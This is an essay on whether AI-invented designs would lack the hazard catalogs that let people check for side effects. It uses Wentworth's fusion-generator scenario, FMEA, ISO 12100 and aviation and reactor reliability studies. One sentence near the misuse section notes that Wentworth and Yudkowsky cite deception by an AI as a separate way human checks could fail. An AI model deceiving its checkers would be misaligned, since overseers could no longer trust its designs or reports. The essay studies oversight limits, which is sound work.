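# Whether Novel Designs Lack the Hazard Catalogs That Make Effect-Checking Feasible

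## The argument, and what a hazard catalog is

A hazard catalog is a list of the ways a class of artifacts has caused harm or stopped working. Engineers use it as a checklist when they examine a new artifact of that class. Machine builders, chemists, aircraft manufacturers and programmers all keep such lists. One argument in AI safety holds that the most valuable designs an AI could produce would have no such catalog. People could confirm that a design does its job, but they would have no practical way to confirm that it has no harmful side effects. The argument applies to any plan in which AI systems invent things and people decide whether to approve them.

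John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, illustrated the problem in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020). In the story, a user asks GPT-N, an imagined successor to OpenAI's GPT language models, to design a cheap and simple fusion generator that fits in a garage and powers a house. The generator works as requested, the user posts the plans online, and cheap, clean power spreads around the world. The user never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb. GPT-N would have answered yes, but nothing in the request called for that information. Other people eventually work it out, and because nobody can take the plans back by then, anyone with a garage can build a thermonuclear warhead.

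GPT-N neither lies nor makes a mistake in this story. The story does not need an AI, since a human inventor who spent years on the same generator could overlook the same question. But a powerful AI would change how often people face designs that they could not have produced themselves and cannot easily think through.

The user checked the generator against its specification, the stated list of what an artifact must do and the limits it must keep within, such as its power output, its price, and fitting in a space the size of a garage. The user could derive a test from each line. The user did no effect-checking, which means looking for harmful things that an artifact does or makes possible beyond its specification. For those harms, there was no line from which to derive a test. The user could have added a line, such as "nobody can convert it into a weapon", but only after thinking of the weapon.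 Once engineers know of a harm, they can write a limit against it and test for that limit like any other, so the boundary between the two kinds of checking shifts as people learn.

A hazard is a state or property of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. A failure mode is a particular way in which a part or system stops working as intended. The two often occur together, but not always. In *Engineering and Software Engineering*, Michael Jackson describes early pendulum clocks, which ran fast in winter and slow in summer until clockmakers found a pendulum that compensated for temperature. This failure mode put nobody in danger. A hazard can also exist while every component works. A comment under Wentworth's post retells the story of an airplane, perhaps the B-52, whose identical flap and landing gear levers sat side by side. Both levers worked, but pilots coming in to land kept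 retracting the gear by accident. Adding a little rubber wheel to the landing gear lever solved the problem. The generator's hazard is of the same sort, so a list of broken parts would not have included it.

### Why engineers do not check effects one by one

An engineer trying to examine everything a new artifact might do would never finish. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts that might affect each other and 161,700 groups of three, without counting the effects of heat, wear, dirt or the operator's habits. The machine's surroundings add still more cases. Jackson describes a control system for the lifts in a building with shops, offices and apartments. Its designers have to consider traffic that changes by the hour, emergency operation by the fire department, tests by the licensing authority and periodic maintenance. These situations overlap, as when a fault appears during a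 test and the test engineer's safety depends on how the system responds. Telephone engineers had a similar problem in the late twentieth century, when features such as call forwarding and call barring interacted in surprising and sometimes potentially harmful ways.

Wentworth argues that people lack the processing power to understand all the consequences of a large change, and that in general they will not even know the right questions to ask. Yet engineers approve new machines every day, most of them acceptably safe, by narrowing the problem before they begin.

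Restricting the context of use is one way to shrink it. Jackson points out that a pendulum clock cannot keep time on a ship at sea or under water, and nobody needs to calculate how it would behave on the moon. Within the intended context, however, engineers have to design for whatever conditions occur, and a clockmaker could not have sold a clock for use in only one season.

The catalog further narrows the possible interactions to the few dozen that have hurt someone or stopped something before. An engineer can turn each entry into a question with an answer, and a team can finish a list of thirty such questions. Effect-checking is finite in practice because it leaves out any harm missing from the catalog.

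### Four catalogs in use

Engineers use lists of failure modes most directly in failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA. A team goes through a design part by part. For each part the members write down the ways it can fail and what each failure would do to the rest of the system. They then judge how severe the effect would be, how likely the failure is, and how likely someone is to detect it in time. In a common version they score each judgment from 1 to 10, giving high detection scores to failures that are hard to detect, and multiply:

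priority = severity × occurrence × detection

Suppose a valve can stick shut, with scores of 9, 3 and 4, or leak slowly, with scores of 4, 6 and 2. Multiplying the scores gives 108 for sticking and 48 for leaking, so the team deals with the sticking first.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the arithmetic is easy, but filling in the failure modes is hard. For standard parts, teams draw on lists that others have compiled. A valve, for example, can fail to open, fail to close, stick partway or leak. In *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* (2025), Stacey, Eckert and colleagues class FMEA as a heuristic method, meaning that its results depend on its users' knowledge and skill. They contrast it with methods that reliably and repeatably compute an output from inputs. A team facing an entirely new kind of part would have the form and the scoring scale but no compiled list of failure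 modes.

For machinery, the broadest catalog is Annex B of ISO 12100, the international standard on risk assessment for machines. iTeh Standards' *ISO 12100:2010* describes the annex as providing examples of hazards and hazardous events to help designers identify those in their own machines. Its first table lists types of hazard with their origins and potential consequences. The origins of mechanical hazards, for example, include acceleration, angular parts and the approach of a moving element. IDEC, a maker of industrial control and safety equipment, reproduces an extract in its guide to risk assessment. It warns that the list neither covers all hazards nor ranks them, but recommends it as very helpful. The contents of a draft revision, ELOT's *prEN ISO 12100*, still include the annex, with separate tables for hazards, hazardous situations and hazardous events.

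*Laws and Regulations*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), describes two tiers of narrower standards below the general one. Type-B standards deal with one aspect of safety or one safeguard across many kinds of machine, such as surface temperature or two-hand controls. Type-C standards set detailed requirements for a particular machine or group of machines. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, gives mechanical power presses as an example. Someone designing a machine that nobody has built before has no type-C standard to start from, as a power press designer does, but still has the general annex.

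*Bretherick's Handbook of Reactive Chemical Hazards* collects reports of fires, explosions and violent reactions and arranges them by substance. A chemist who plans to mix two compounds looks up both and reads what happened when others combined them. A missing entry shows only that the compilers found no report. A newly synthesized molecule has no entry of its own, but the handbook also covers classes of compounds, such as organic peroxides, and a chemist can recognize that a new molecule belongs to a dangerous class.

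The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) numbers and describes each known type of software flaw that can make a program insecure. Reviewers and automatic scanners search code for these flaws. Companies also keep private catalogs, such as Boeing's internal design volume.

Pitt (2001), in *What Engineers Know*, regards this habit of recording as distinctive of engineering. Solutions to particular kinds of problem are "catalogued and recorded" in reference works, where engineers in other areas can use them too. Pitt adds that an engineer needs to know which book to look in. A new design requires a lot of this skill, which is easy to overlook.

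### Checking a saw, a bridge and an airliner

A power saw shows how the check works for a familiar machine. iTeh Standards' *EN 1870-7:2002/prA1* covers a European standard for one type of circular sawing machine and lists significant hazards. The mechanical hazards are cutting, shearing, entanglement, crushing and drawing-in. The others are electricity, noise, radiation (including lasers), dust and combustible material, ergonomics, unexpected start-up, power failure, and break-up during operation.

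An engineer turns each entry in the catalog into a question about the saw. Can a hand reach the blade? Can the feed catch a sleeve and pull the arm in? If the power fails mid-cut and then returns, does the blade restart by itself while someone is clearing the jam? If the blade breaks up, where do the pieces go? What does the operator breathe, and could a spark ignite it? Anyone looking at a saw would think of some of these questions, but probably not the one about returning power, because the danger comes when the saw is still and looks harmless. The answers lead the engineer to add guards, switches that stay off after a power cut, and, on some saws, a mechanism that stops the blade when it touches skin.

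The list for the saw does not record which accidents led to its entries, but the history is better known for bridges and airliners. In 1940 the Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge oscillated until it collapsed in a wind of only 40 miles per hour. Its designer, Leonid Moisseiff, had given too little thought to how wind moves a narrow, shallow roadway, especially vertically. According to Jackson (2008), in *Problems, Solutions and Requirements*, the bridge's width was an unusual 1/72 of its span, and the collapse added an analysis of the roadway's vertical oscillation to the checks on later suspension bridges. The de Havilland Comet 1 combined turbojets, a speed of 500 miles per hour and a pressurized cabin. Metal fatigue destroyed it, with cracks starting at the corners of the windows. Designers of pressurized airliners have since had an entry that names the part (the fuselage), the loads (pressure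 and torsion), the mechanism (fatigue) and the place to look (the corners of openings).

From either entry, an engineer can learn what to calculate and where. Neither entry existed before the accident, although oscillation and metal fatigue are not specific to any one bridge or aircraft.

### From a sticking valve to stored energy

Catalog entries differ greatly in how many designs they cover. The table below lists four, from the most specific to the most general.

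| Entry | Designs it covers | What the engineer still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve on this model sticks | One product | Very little: test the valve or replace it |
| Fatigue cracks start at the corners of openings in a pressurized fuselage | Airliners with pressurized cabins | The stress at each corner, and how often it recurs |
| The machine may start unexpectedly | Any powered machine | What could start it, and who might be within reach |
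| Stored energy can escape all at once | Nearly every artifact | Where the energy is, what holds it, and what could let it go |

The CWE has such a scale built in. One of its narrow entries describes a program that writes past the end of a buffer on the stack, a region of memory. Above it are entries for writing outside the bounds of any buffer, then for mishandling memory bounds in general, and at the top for failing to control a resource over its lifetime. The top entry applies even to programs that don't exist yet, but a reviewer who knew only that entry would have little idea what to look for.

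General entries still apply when a design changes. Jackson describes a new kind of parking brake that the driver set with a button and that released automatically when someone pressed the accelerator. A test driver stopped in front of the factory gates, pressed the button and got out to open them. The brake released, and the car moved. No list for cars could have had an entry for that brake, because it was new, but the entry "unexpected start-up" from the list for sawing machines fits this case well.

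General entries give engineers less direction than specific ones. Jackson grants that general principles are very valuable, but finds them harder to recall when they matter and harder to apply to a specific artifact. Designing a part reminds an engineer of the lessons tied to it, whereas the engineer has to remember a principle about energy unprompted and then work out how it applies.

This affects how much we can conclude from the fusion story. Even a short general list of hazards would include stored energy and radiation, and would lead a checker to ask how much energy the generator could release and how fast. That question is close to the one about the bomb, and GPT-N would have answered it truthfully. On this reading, the problem was mainly that the user didn't consult a catalog, not that the user lacked one. The harder cases are those where the general question is easy to think of but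 nobody can answer it, because the answer depends on the details of how the new device behaves. For example, anyone can ask whether a new material could harm people.

### Normal and radical design

The distinction between normal and radical design, drawn by the aeronautical engineer and historian of technology Walter Vincenti, best separates designs with a rich hazard catalog from those with a thin one. Jackson quotes Vincenti as saying that in normal design the engineer "knows at the outset how the device in question works" and what its customary features are. In radical design, the working principle or the layout is largely unknown. The designer has never seen such a device and hopes only to make one that works well enough to deserve further development.

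Vincenti's example of normal design is the aircraft engine before the turbojet. Its designer took for granted that it would have pistons, burn gasoline and run on a four-stroke cycle. The choice of cooling determined the arrangement of the cylinders. The designer still had to save weight and fuel or raise the power, which was often hard.

Jackson uses Karl Benz's 1886 car, a radical design, to show how far radicalness goes. Benz had already worked successfully on gasoline engines, but steering was unfamiliar to him. The car had a single front wheel, which made it unstable on any but the smoothest surface, and a short crank that gave the driver too little control. A builder of horse-drawn carriages had patented a way of steering two front wheels some seventy years earlier, and a steam vehicle in France had used it ten years earlier. Benz did not know of it, rediscovered the principle, and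 obtained his own patent in 1891. He had no catalog for motorcars to consult, and the entry that would have helped him was in the records of another trade. Pitt's skill of knowing where to look matters most in this situation.

Jackson concludes that no design is radical in every respect, because designers always bring some relevant knowledge. So a new design rarely lacks a hazard catalog entirely. Its catalog has good entries for some parts, borrowed entries for others, and none for whatever is new, including how old parts affect one another in an untried arrangement.

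Filling the gaps takes a long time. Cars supported an international industry by about 1905, but by Jackson's account car design did not become normal design until the 1920s. Around 1918 pilots began asking for aircraft that were stable, responsive and unsurprising to fly. Designers, pilots and instrument engineers then took more than twenty years to establish which measurable properties would make an aircraft fly that way. Their findings applied to the usual aircraft of the time, which had a single straight wing and a tail at the rear.

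Jackson also argues that lessons from failures need a normal design to attach to, and contrasts the Tacoma Narrows bridge with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software defects led to massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Suspension bridges have standard parts with standard names, so engineers could tie the lesson of the 1940 collapse to particular parts. The Therac-25's investigators could name the turntable, the mirror and the magnet, but the parts of its software had no standard names. They identified specific errors, yet their recommendations dealt mostly with the development process: documentation, testing, audit trails and avoiding dangerous coding practices. Nearly twenty-five years later, newer radiotherapy machines were involved in many more very similar incidents.

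Two cases cannot establish a rule, and hospitals and manufacturers may have repeated the errors for reasons unrelated to missing names. The CWE also shows that people can catalog software flaws without a normal design for each application. It has an entry for the race condition, a timing flaw that contributed to the Therac-25 overdoses. A reviewer can learn from that entry to look for data that two processes share without coordination, but needs to know about radiotherapy machines to see that the result in this one could be a beam at the wrong strength.

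### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument combines points from writers on AI risk and writers on engineering, and no single author sets out all of it.

1. Effect-checking is feasible only if the checkers have a short list of things to look for.
2. Such lists come from experience with similar artifacts.
3. The most valuable AI designs will be unlike those artifacts.
4. Nothing else can supply the list.

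Therefore people will be able to check whether the most valuable AI designs meet their specifications, but not whether they have other harmful effects.

The need for a list is implicit in Wentworth's remark that a system is not safe if its safety relies on a human asking the right questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky states the underlying difficulty most strongly in an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He argues that a powerful AI searches through options people do not consider, and that the consequences of its outputs depend on a real world that people know only in part. He adds that if an AI produces a plan people could not have made, it uses facts they lack, so they cannot work out all the plan's results from what they know.

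Yudkowsky draws a broad conclusion and a narrow one. The broad conclusion is that people cannot inspect the output of an AGI (artificial general intelligence) and determine whether its consequences will be good. The narrow one is about "pivotal" outputs, those strong enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His stock example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run, which he uses to illustrate the power needed and does not propose doing. In his view, there is no pivotal output that people could check first and then use to save the world. The narrow conclusion does not cover an AI-designed pump or battery, but the broad one does if the designer is an AGI. The essay sets a very high standard for checking, which is that people can understand all the effects of a plan before anyone carries it out. Engineers have never met that standard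 for their own bridges, though they have met a lower one with the help of lists of hazards. The essay does not show that the lower standard is out of reach for new designs that fall short of pivotal.

Jackson is most useful on the connection between hazard lists and experience, and gives case histories in which engineers learned the lesson after a collapse. But experience has to include more than accidents. W. F. Durand and E. P. Lesley tested 150 propeller designs between 1915 and 1926 to learn how propellers behave. According to Jackson, advances in thermodynamics gave engineers the scientific basis for eliminating boiler explosions in high-pressure steam engines. Jackson also quotes Henry Petroski, who writes on engineering failure, on the need for engineers to understand both real and "imagined" failures. If engineers can imagine failures systematically, they can add some entries to a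 hazard catalog without waiting for a failure to occur.

Yudkowsky's essay supports the same premise with a different argument. He concedes that people can solve very difficult problems when they have plenty of time and unlimited retries, as they usually do in science. A hazard catalog is largely a record of those retries. He worries about cases in which the first serious error leaves no one alive to record it.

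Wentworth argues that valuable AI designs will be unfamiliar because the main attraction of powerful AI is that it can reason about systems too complicated for humans, and the dangers of those systems are likely to be nonobvious. But a complicated design need not be novel. A new processor chip is enormously complicated, yet it can be a normal design in Vincenti's sense, with an extensive hazard catalog. Yudkowsky comes closer to novelty with the example of an air conditioner in the thirteenth century. People of that time could study a correct drawing of the machine and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on regularities of nature that they did not know. Whether valuable AI designs will depend on unknown regularities or be complicated arrangements of familiar things is a factual question, and neither writer offers evidence from actual AI designs to settle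 it.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), in which Wentworth retells the fusion story, contains the fullest defense of the last premise, that nothing else can supply the list. Testing draws attention to problems that occur during the tests, but further testing does not prompt anyone to look for problems that don't occur there. Wentworth's historical example is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly and whose harm to people became visible only after decades of large-scale use. Experts may not help either, because people outside a field have trouble telling good experts from bad ones. Whether people could ask the AI for the missing questions is a separate debate. The essay does not discuss HAZOP and STPA, engineers' methods for finding hazards systematically, so the premise is broader than Wentworth's defense of it.

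A commenter on the original post doubts the pessimism behind the whole chain. The commenter suspects that accident rates have been falling for centuries as people come to understand how accidents happen and take more care with dangerous technology. Programmers, for example, already rely on debuggers and type systems to catch errors they would miss. If opportunities for error keep getting rarer fast enough, their total need not grow without limit. Neither side offers figures. Even if the commenter is right about the trend, falling rates would partly reflect growing hazard catalogs, and a long-run average is little guide to the safety of the first designs of a new kind.

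### The objection that the story is about misuse

Another commenter under the post objects that the fusion story describes a dangerous technology coming within everyone's reach, not a failure of AI alignment. Misuse has different remedies, since developers could keep the model's weights private and closely control what a released model can do. A further comment points out that an amateur with a design for a bomb would still have to obtain the materials and hide the work.

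These are fair points against the bomb version of the story, but they do not change the user's position. A small group of careful, well-meaning people with exclusive access to the model could still request a generator, test it against its specification and publish the plans without thinking of weapons. Access controls keep out people who want to do harm, so they would not stop this group.

The argument about catalogs holds even when nobody is malicious. One comment applies the same reasoning to a generator that leaks radiation, or one that explodes at random because its materials were impure. The owner is the victim and nobody has misused anything, but the checkers still need to know to ask about shielding or impurities. The comment also describes a problem for models that imitate human writing. Suppose that every easy fusion design carries a serious danger, that 99 of 100 inventors notice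 it and publish nothing, and that one misses it and publishes. Every published design then comes from an inventor who missed the danger, and a model that imitates those designs will repeat the oversight. The numbers are invented, and the reasoning applies less well to a model that works out designs for itself, but it describes how a hazard could go unmentioned without anyone hiding it.

Wentworth and Yudkowsky both list deception by an AI as a separate reason human checks might fail.

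## How much safety depends on experience with similar designs

The argument's second premise is that hazard catalogs come from experience with similar artifacts. John Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, makes the strongest case for it. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), he recalls an infrastructure manager at a forum on nuclear energy who reasoned that engineers had learned to build safe jetliners and could therefore build safe reactors. Downer rejects the inference. In his account, engineers spent almost seventy years learning to make one kind of airplane safe, rather than complicated machines in general, and most of what they know applies only to that kind. If he is right, a radical design starts without most of the knowledge that makes jetliners safe, however good its designer is.

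### How long a test would have to run

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves new airliners in the United States, requires every safety-critical system on a jetliner to have a mean time to failure (the average time a system runs before it fails) of more than a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each airliner has many critical systems.

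A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and a convincing test would take longer still. Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). If λ were 3/t, that probability would be e^(−3), or about 5%. A tester who has seen no failures in t hours can therefore say, with 95% confidence:

failure rate < 3 / t (approximately)

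To lower this bound to one failure per billion hours, the tester needs three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 342 years.

Littlewood and Strigini use a Bayesian method, which starts from the observer's prior beliefs and updates them on the evidence. An observer with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours. Even odds is a weaker standard than 95% confidence, but it still takes a billion failure-free hours to support a median life of a billion hours. Strong prior beliefs would shorten the test, but the observer would need a reason to hold them.

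In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure of a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The wait is over a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

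Finding and fixing faults during testing does not improve reliability enough. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones are rare and each repair improves the system less. In test data from one command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that a nearly twelvefold increase in total test time produced less than a fourfold increase in mean time to failure. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from another program's early repairs and estimated that the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required reliability, and that waiting for the last of those faults to appear would take about 340,000 years.

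The limits of testing differ from system to system. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs per second, so testing must cover an enormous number. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a system that receives one input a month could meet the same standard after 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, add that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubts are then about the simulation and whether the program that marks the answers right or wrong can make mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini stand by their earlier message, but they reject the idea that one numerical limit applies to every system.

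### Multiplying small probabilities

Engineers reach failure probabilities like one in a billion by combining tests with redundancy, meaning spare parts that can take over from failed ones. If each of two parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. Engineers can test the parts to establish the 1 in 10,000 figure, then calculate the chance that both fail.

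The calculation is only as good as its assumption that parts fail independently. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a Boeing 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 after flying through volcanic ash. The industry had considered losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded, and the shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems, each a backup for the others. To multiply the probabilities safely, engineers need to know what could disable several parts at once. A hazard catalog is a list of such causes, to which volcanic ash was added after 1982.

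### No test matches real use in every way that matters

Downer's deeper objection is what philosophers call the problem of relevance. A test is informative only if it resembles real use in every way that matters. The two might differ in endless ways, and there is no rigorous method for working out which differences matter.

His example is the test in which engineers run a jet engine at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Specialists have argued for years about which species to use, how many birds to fire and how fast. Engineers had to realize that moisture could matter, and nobody can prove that the list of such details is complete.

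Other scholars of engineering are less troubled. Downer cites Vincenti, who sees engineering as a search for what is useful more than for what is true, and the historian Edward Constant, who observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time." Downer accepts this for ordinary artifacts. His objection applies to extreme reliability, where a small error in a test can outweigh the risk engineers are trying to measure. In a later essay, *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he calls the difficulty a "march of nines." To go from 99.99% to 99.999% reliability, engineers have to understand events that occur once in 100,000 hours instead of once in 10,000.

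The strength of the second premise depends on how rare a harm has to be. Suppose an AI designs a new garden pump, and buyers would accept one breakdown per 10,000 hours. Thirty pumps that each run for 1,000 hours without failing would meet that standard in six weeks. The test might still differ from real gardens in important ways, but the result would be a flooded lawn. A new reactor or a drug for a billion people has to meet a far higher standard.

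The 3/t bound also assumes a constant failure rate, so it can miss harms that build up slowly. A thousand machines running for a year log as many hours as ten running for a century, but none is more than a year old at the end. The bound does not cover harms that testers do not recognize as failures, such as the conversion of Wentworth's fusion generator into a bomb.

### The three supports

Jetliners are extraordinarily reliable, and regulators correctly predict this before the airplanes enter service. Downer calls this a paradox, since tests and calculations cannot justify such predictions. He argues that regulators actually rely on the record of earlier airplanes rather than on the formal calculations. They look at how those airplanes performed, satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, and assume that the new model will be about as reliable as the old ones. An army judges a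 rifle in much the same way, by how often similar rifles have failed.

This method depends on three things, the first of which is service experience. About 11,500 commercial jets were in service in the mid-1990s, according to Cosgrove (1994), in *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation*. If each flew 3,000 hours a year, an assumed figure, the fleet would have taken 87 years to log the three billion hours needed to show that one system meets its allowance of one failure per billion hours. Checking many systems together is much faster. If an airplane has a hundred critical systems with that same allowance, the total allowance is one failure per ten million hours, which the same fleet could check in less than a year. That would confirm only an average for the hundred systems, and only if the airplanes are similar enough to count together.

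The second support is design stability, Downer's term for the industry's reluctance to depart from designs whose behavior it knows. This reluctance keeps aircraft designs similar. Electronic flight controls and composite materials both promised to save weight and therefore fuel, but manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used both for decades. Air forces accept much greater risks in return for an advantage in combat, so they in effect tested these technologies for the airlines.

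The third support is recursive practice, Constant's term for learning from each failure and building the lesson into later designs. According to Cosgrove, airlines report problems to the manufacturer's field representatives, and the manufacturer changes the design and issues a service bulletin for airplanes already flying. The FAA can make the change mandatory if it affects safety. Engineers planning a new model also study what went wrong with previous ones. Boeing compiles what it has learned from service in a volume called "Design Objectives and Criteria," which Downer describes as a canonical text in planning its new jetliners. This volume is a hazard catalog, and Boeing could not have written it before the airplanes had flown.

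Lessons from service can be very specific. In 1988 an 18-foot section of the upper fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant died. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, explains that salt water had crept between the aluminum sheets of the skin and forced them apart, stressing the rivets and starting fatigue cracks. Boeing's engineers had divided the skin into ten-inch panels surrounded by strips to stop a tear from spreading, so that a rupture would open one small flap and let the pressure out safely. They had allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long and reasonably, but wrongly, believed that any tear would stay small.

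The airplane was 19 years old and had made 89,680 landings, more than any other in the fleet. No test program before its first flight could have reproduced that history. Cosgrove follows the official investigation, which blamed the airline's maintenance program for missing the damage. Downer puts more weight on the mistaken belief about tears. Both explanations fit the facts, since better inspections would have caught the cracks, and understanding tears correctly would have made inspections seem more urgent. Afterward the industry gave up the principle that a properly inspected airplane could fly indefinitely and began to encourage replacing parts periodically.

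A lesson about salt water, one bonding method and one arrangement of rivets helps someone design another aluminum fuselage, but it is of little use for designing a flying wing made of a new material. For this reason Downer thinks the supports work only in combination. Long service exposes rare failures, investigation turns them into lessons, and a stable design keeps the lessons useful. When an engineer changes the design, many of the specific entries in the catalog no longer apply, and mainly the general ones remain useful.

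### How stable jetliner design has been

Jetliners have changed more than this account suggests. Like Downer, *Composite Structures, Design, Safety and Innovation* says that aluminum aircraft became safe through trial and error and service experience, but it also says that very little of this knowledge carries over to composites. Downer cites Slayton and Spinardi's finding that many aviation engineers consider the move to composites a radical innovation. He replies that this only shows how conservative the industry's idea of innovation is. His reply would be more convincing with an independent measure of how much a design has changed, because without one, anyone can call a change small if it succeeds and radical if it fails.

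Regulators certified the Airbus A320, which depended on digital electronics to fly. *Design for validation*, a paper on building systems that people can check rigorously, quotes a senior official at the British aviation authority admitting that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software. Experience with electronic flight controls in military aircraft may have given regulators good reason for confidence, but those aircraft ran different programs.

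Littlewood and Strigini describe this difficulty in statistical terms. When engineers predict the behavior of a new product from older ones, they can go wrong because they have seen too few older products or because the new one does not belong in the same group. Statistics can be used to estimate only the first error. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building an electronic flight control system, and they find no accepted way to measure the similarity.

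Long experience with a design helps a company only if the company keeps using what it learned. The 737 had been in service for decades, and Boeing had perhaps the best hazard catalog in the industry. Yet Downer attributes the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 to avoidable design shortcomings, and he says the door plug that blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024 did so apparently because bolts were missing. He suspects that Boeing's culture had come to favor managers over engineers.

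### Reactors

Nuclear reactors are few, and their designs vary. About 400 commercial reactors were operating in 2011. They use several working principles, each type has gone through generations that differ considerably, and builders adapt even reactors of the same model to local earthquake and flood risks.

Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, report that safety assessments now commonly put the time between catastrophic failures at more than a million reactor-years. Demonstrating this by the 3/t rule would take three million reactor-years without such a failure. Four hundred reactors would take 7,500 years to accumulate that much experience, even if all were identical.

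Serious meltdowns have so far been much more frequent than promised. Downer cites estimates of one per 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years. The comparison is not entirely fair to new reactors, since the accidents happened in older ones and the most impressive promises concern recent designs. Nuclear experts made this point after Chernobyl and Fukushima by stressing how much those reactors differed from the ones in their own countries. Downer replies that if accidents elsewhere are irrelevant to a reactor, so are accident-free years elsewhere. Experts who set aside the accidents for this reason have to rely on tests and calculations alone.

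Some lessons do transfer. Downer grants that engineers are unlikely to put all of a reactor's backup generators underground again after Fukushima. But the lesson that one flood can disable every backup is far less specific than knowing which rivets crack in salty air. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer extends the same doubt to other technologies that must not fail.

The comparison with jetliners cannot show how much of the difference is due to experience. Airlines lose customers after a crash, which gives manufacturers a strong commercial reason to learn. Cosgrove also credits better weather forecasting, navigation, air traffic control and crew training for part of aviation's improvement, and none of these depends on airframe designs staying much the same.

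### What Concorde's one crash can show

Downer uses Concorde as his test case within aviation because it broke with design stability. Only 14 Concordes entered service, and they cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, more than twice as fast as any jetliner operating today. That speed required a new wing shape, which forced the airplane to land at a steep angle. The steep landing required unusual landing gear and a nose that moved so that the pilots could see the runway. Friction with the air required special alloys and put unprecedented fatigue loads on them.

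Concorde had one fatal accident in 27 years, near Paris in July 2000. A tire burst on a strip of metal that another airplane had dropped on the runway, and the damage led to a fire. Downer says one contributing factor was Concorde's placement of several engines in a single housing, which regulations forbid on other jetliners. He estimates that Concorde made about 50,000 flights in total and concludes that it was an order of magnitude less reliable than conventional airliners.

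One crash in 50,000 flights is 20 per million, but a single event leaves the underlying rate very uncertain. If crashes are rare and independent, the Poisson distribution gives a 95% interval of about 0.025 to 5.6 expected crashes for one observed crash, or about 0.5 to 111 per million flights.

For comparison, Downer cites a calculation by Barnett and Wang that a traveler who took a random flight every day would need 19,000 years to reach better-than-even odds of dying in a crash, or roughly 0.1 deaths per million flights for any one traveler. Concorde's crash killed everyone aboard, so its fatal crash rate can be compared with this figure. At 0.1 per million, the chance of at least one fatal crash in 50,000 flights would have been about 1 in 200, so Concorde was very probably more dangerous than conventional jets. The evidence is consistent with Downer's factor of ten, but also with a factor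 of five or a thousand.

Before the crash, Concorde had made nearly 50,000 flights over a quarter of a century without a fatal accident. By the 3/t rule, applied to flights instead of hours, its true rate could still have been as high as 60 fatal crashes per million flights. That record was too short to show whether Concorde was as safe as a conventional jetliner.

The crash is weaker evidence that novelty was to blame. Concorde had both a new design and very little service experience compared with other jetliners, and one accident is not enough to tell their effects apart. The Soviet Tupolev Tu-144, the other supersonic airliner, made only 55 passenger flights and crashed twice in its lifetime. This supports Downer's conclusion, but the fleet was also small, so it reduces the uncertainty only a little.

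### Estimating what the catalog leaves out

Even a long catalog is incomplete, as the Aloha accident showed. A formula from statistics gives a rough measure of how incomplete. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking:

chance that the next failure is of an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once / all failures recorded

A type seen only once was recently a surprise, so if the record has many such types, surprises are still common. When nearly every type has occurred several times, most of the frequent ones are probably already on the list.

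In an invented example, the makers of a machine have recorded 200 failures and sorted them by type. Thirty types occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a type missing from the catalog is 30/200, or about 15%. If the machines fail 40 times a year, the makers should expect about six failures of new types in the coming year. If the record has 40 types seen once after 2,000 failures, the estimated chance falls to 40/2,000, or 2%.

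The result depends on how finely the makers divide failures into types. If they record "fatigue crack" as one type, they will have fewer surprises than if they count cracks in each location as a separate type. The formula also measures only how often surprises occur, not how much harm they do, and a rare type of failure may be fatal.

More importantly, the formula assumes that future failures will come from the same mix as past ones. This is reasonable while the design and its use stay the same. After a large change, the 15% applies only to the old machine. For a radical design with no record, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. After the first failure it gives 1/1, a 100% chance that the next failure will be new. This is clearly too high, because the first failure may well recur, so the formula is unreliable when the record is very short.

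People might instead rely on the designer's record with other products. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has met its reliability target in all n of its previous uses. For an observer with no prior opinion of the method, the chance that it will succeed again is:

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

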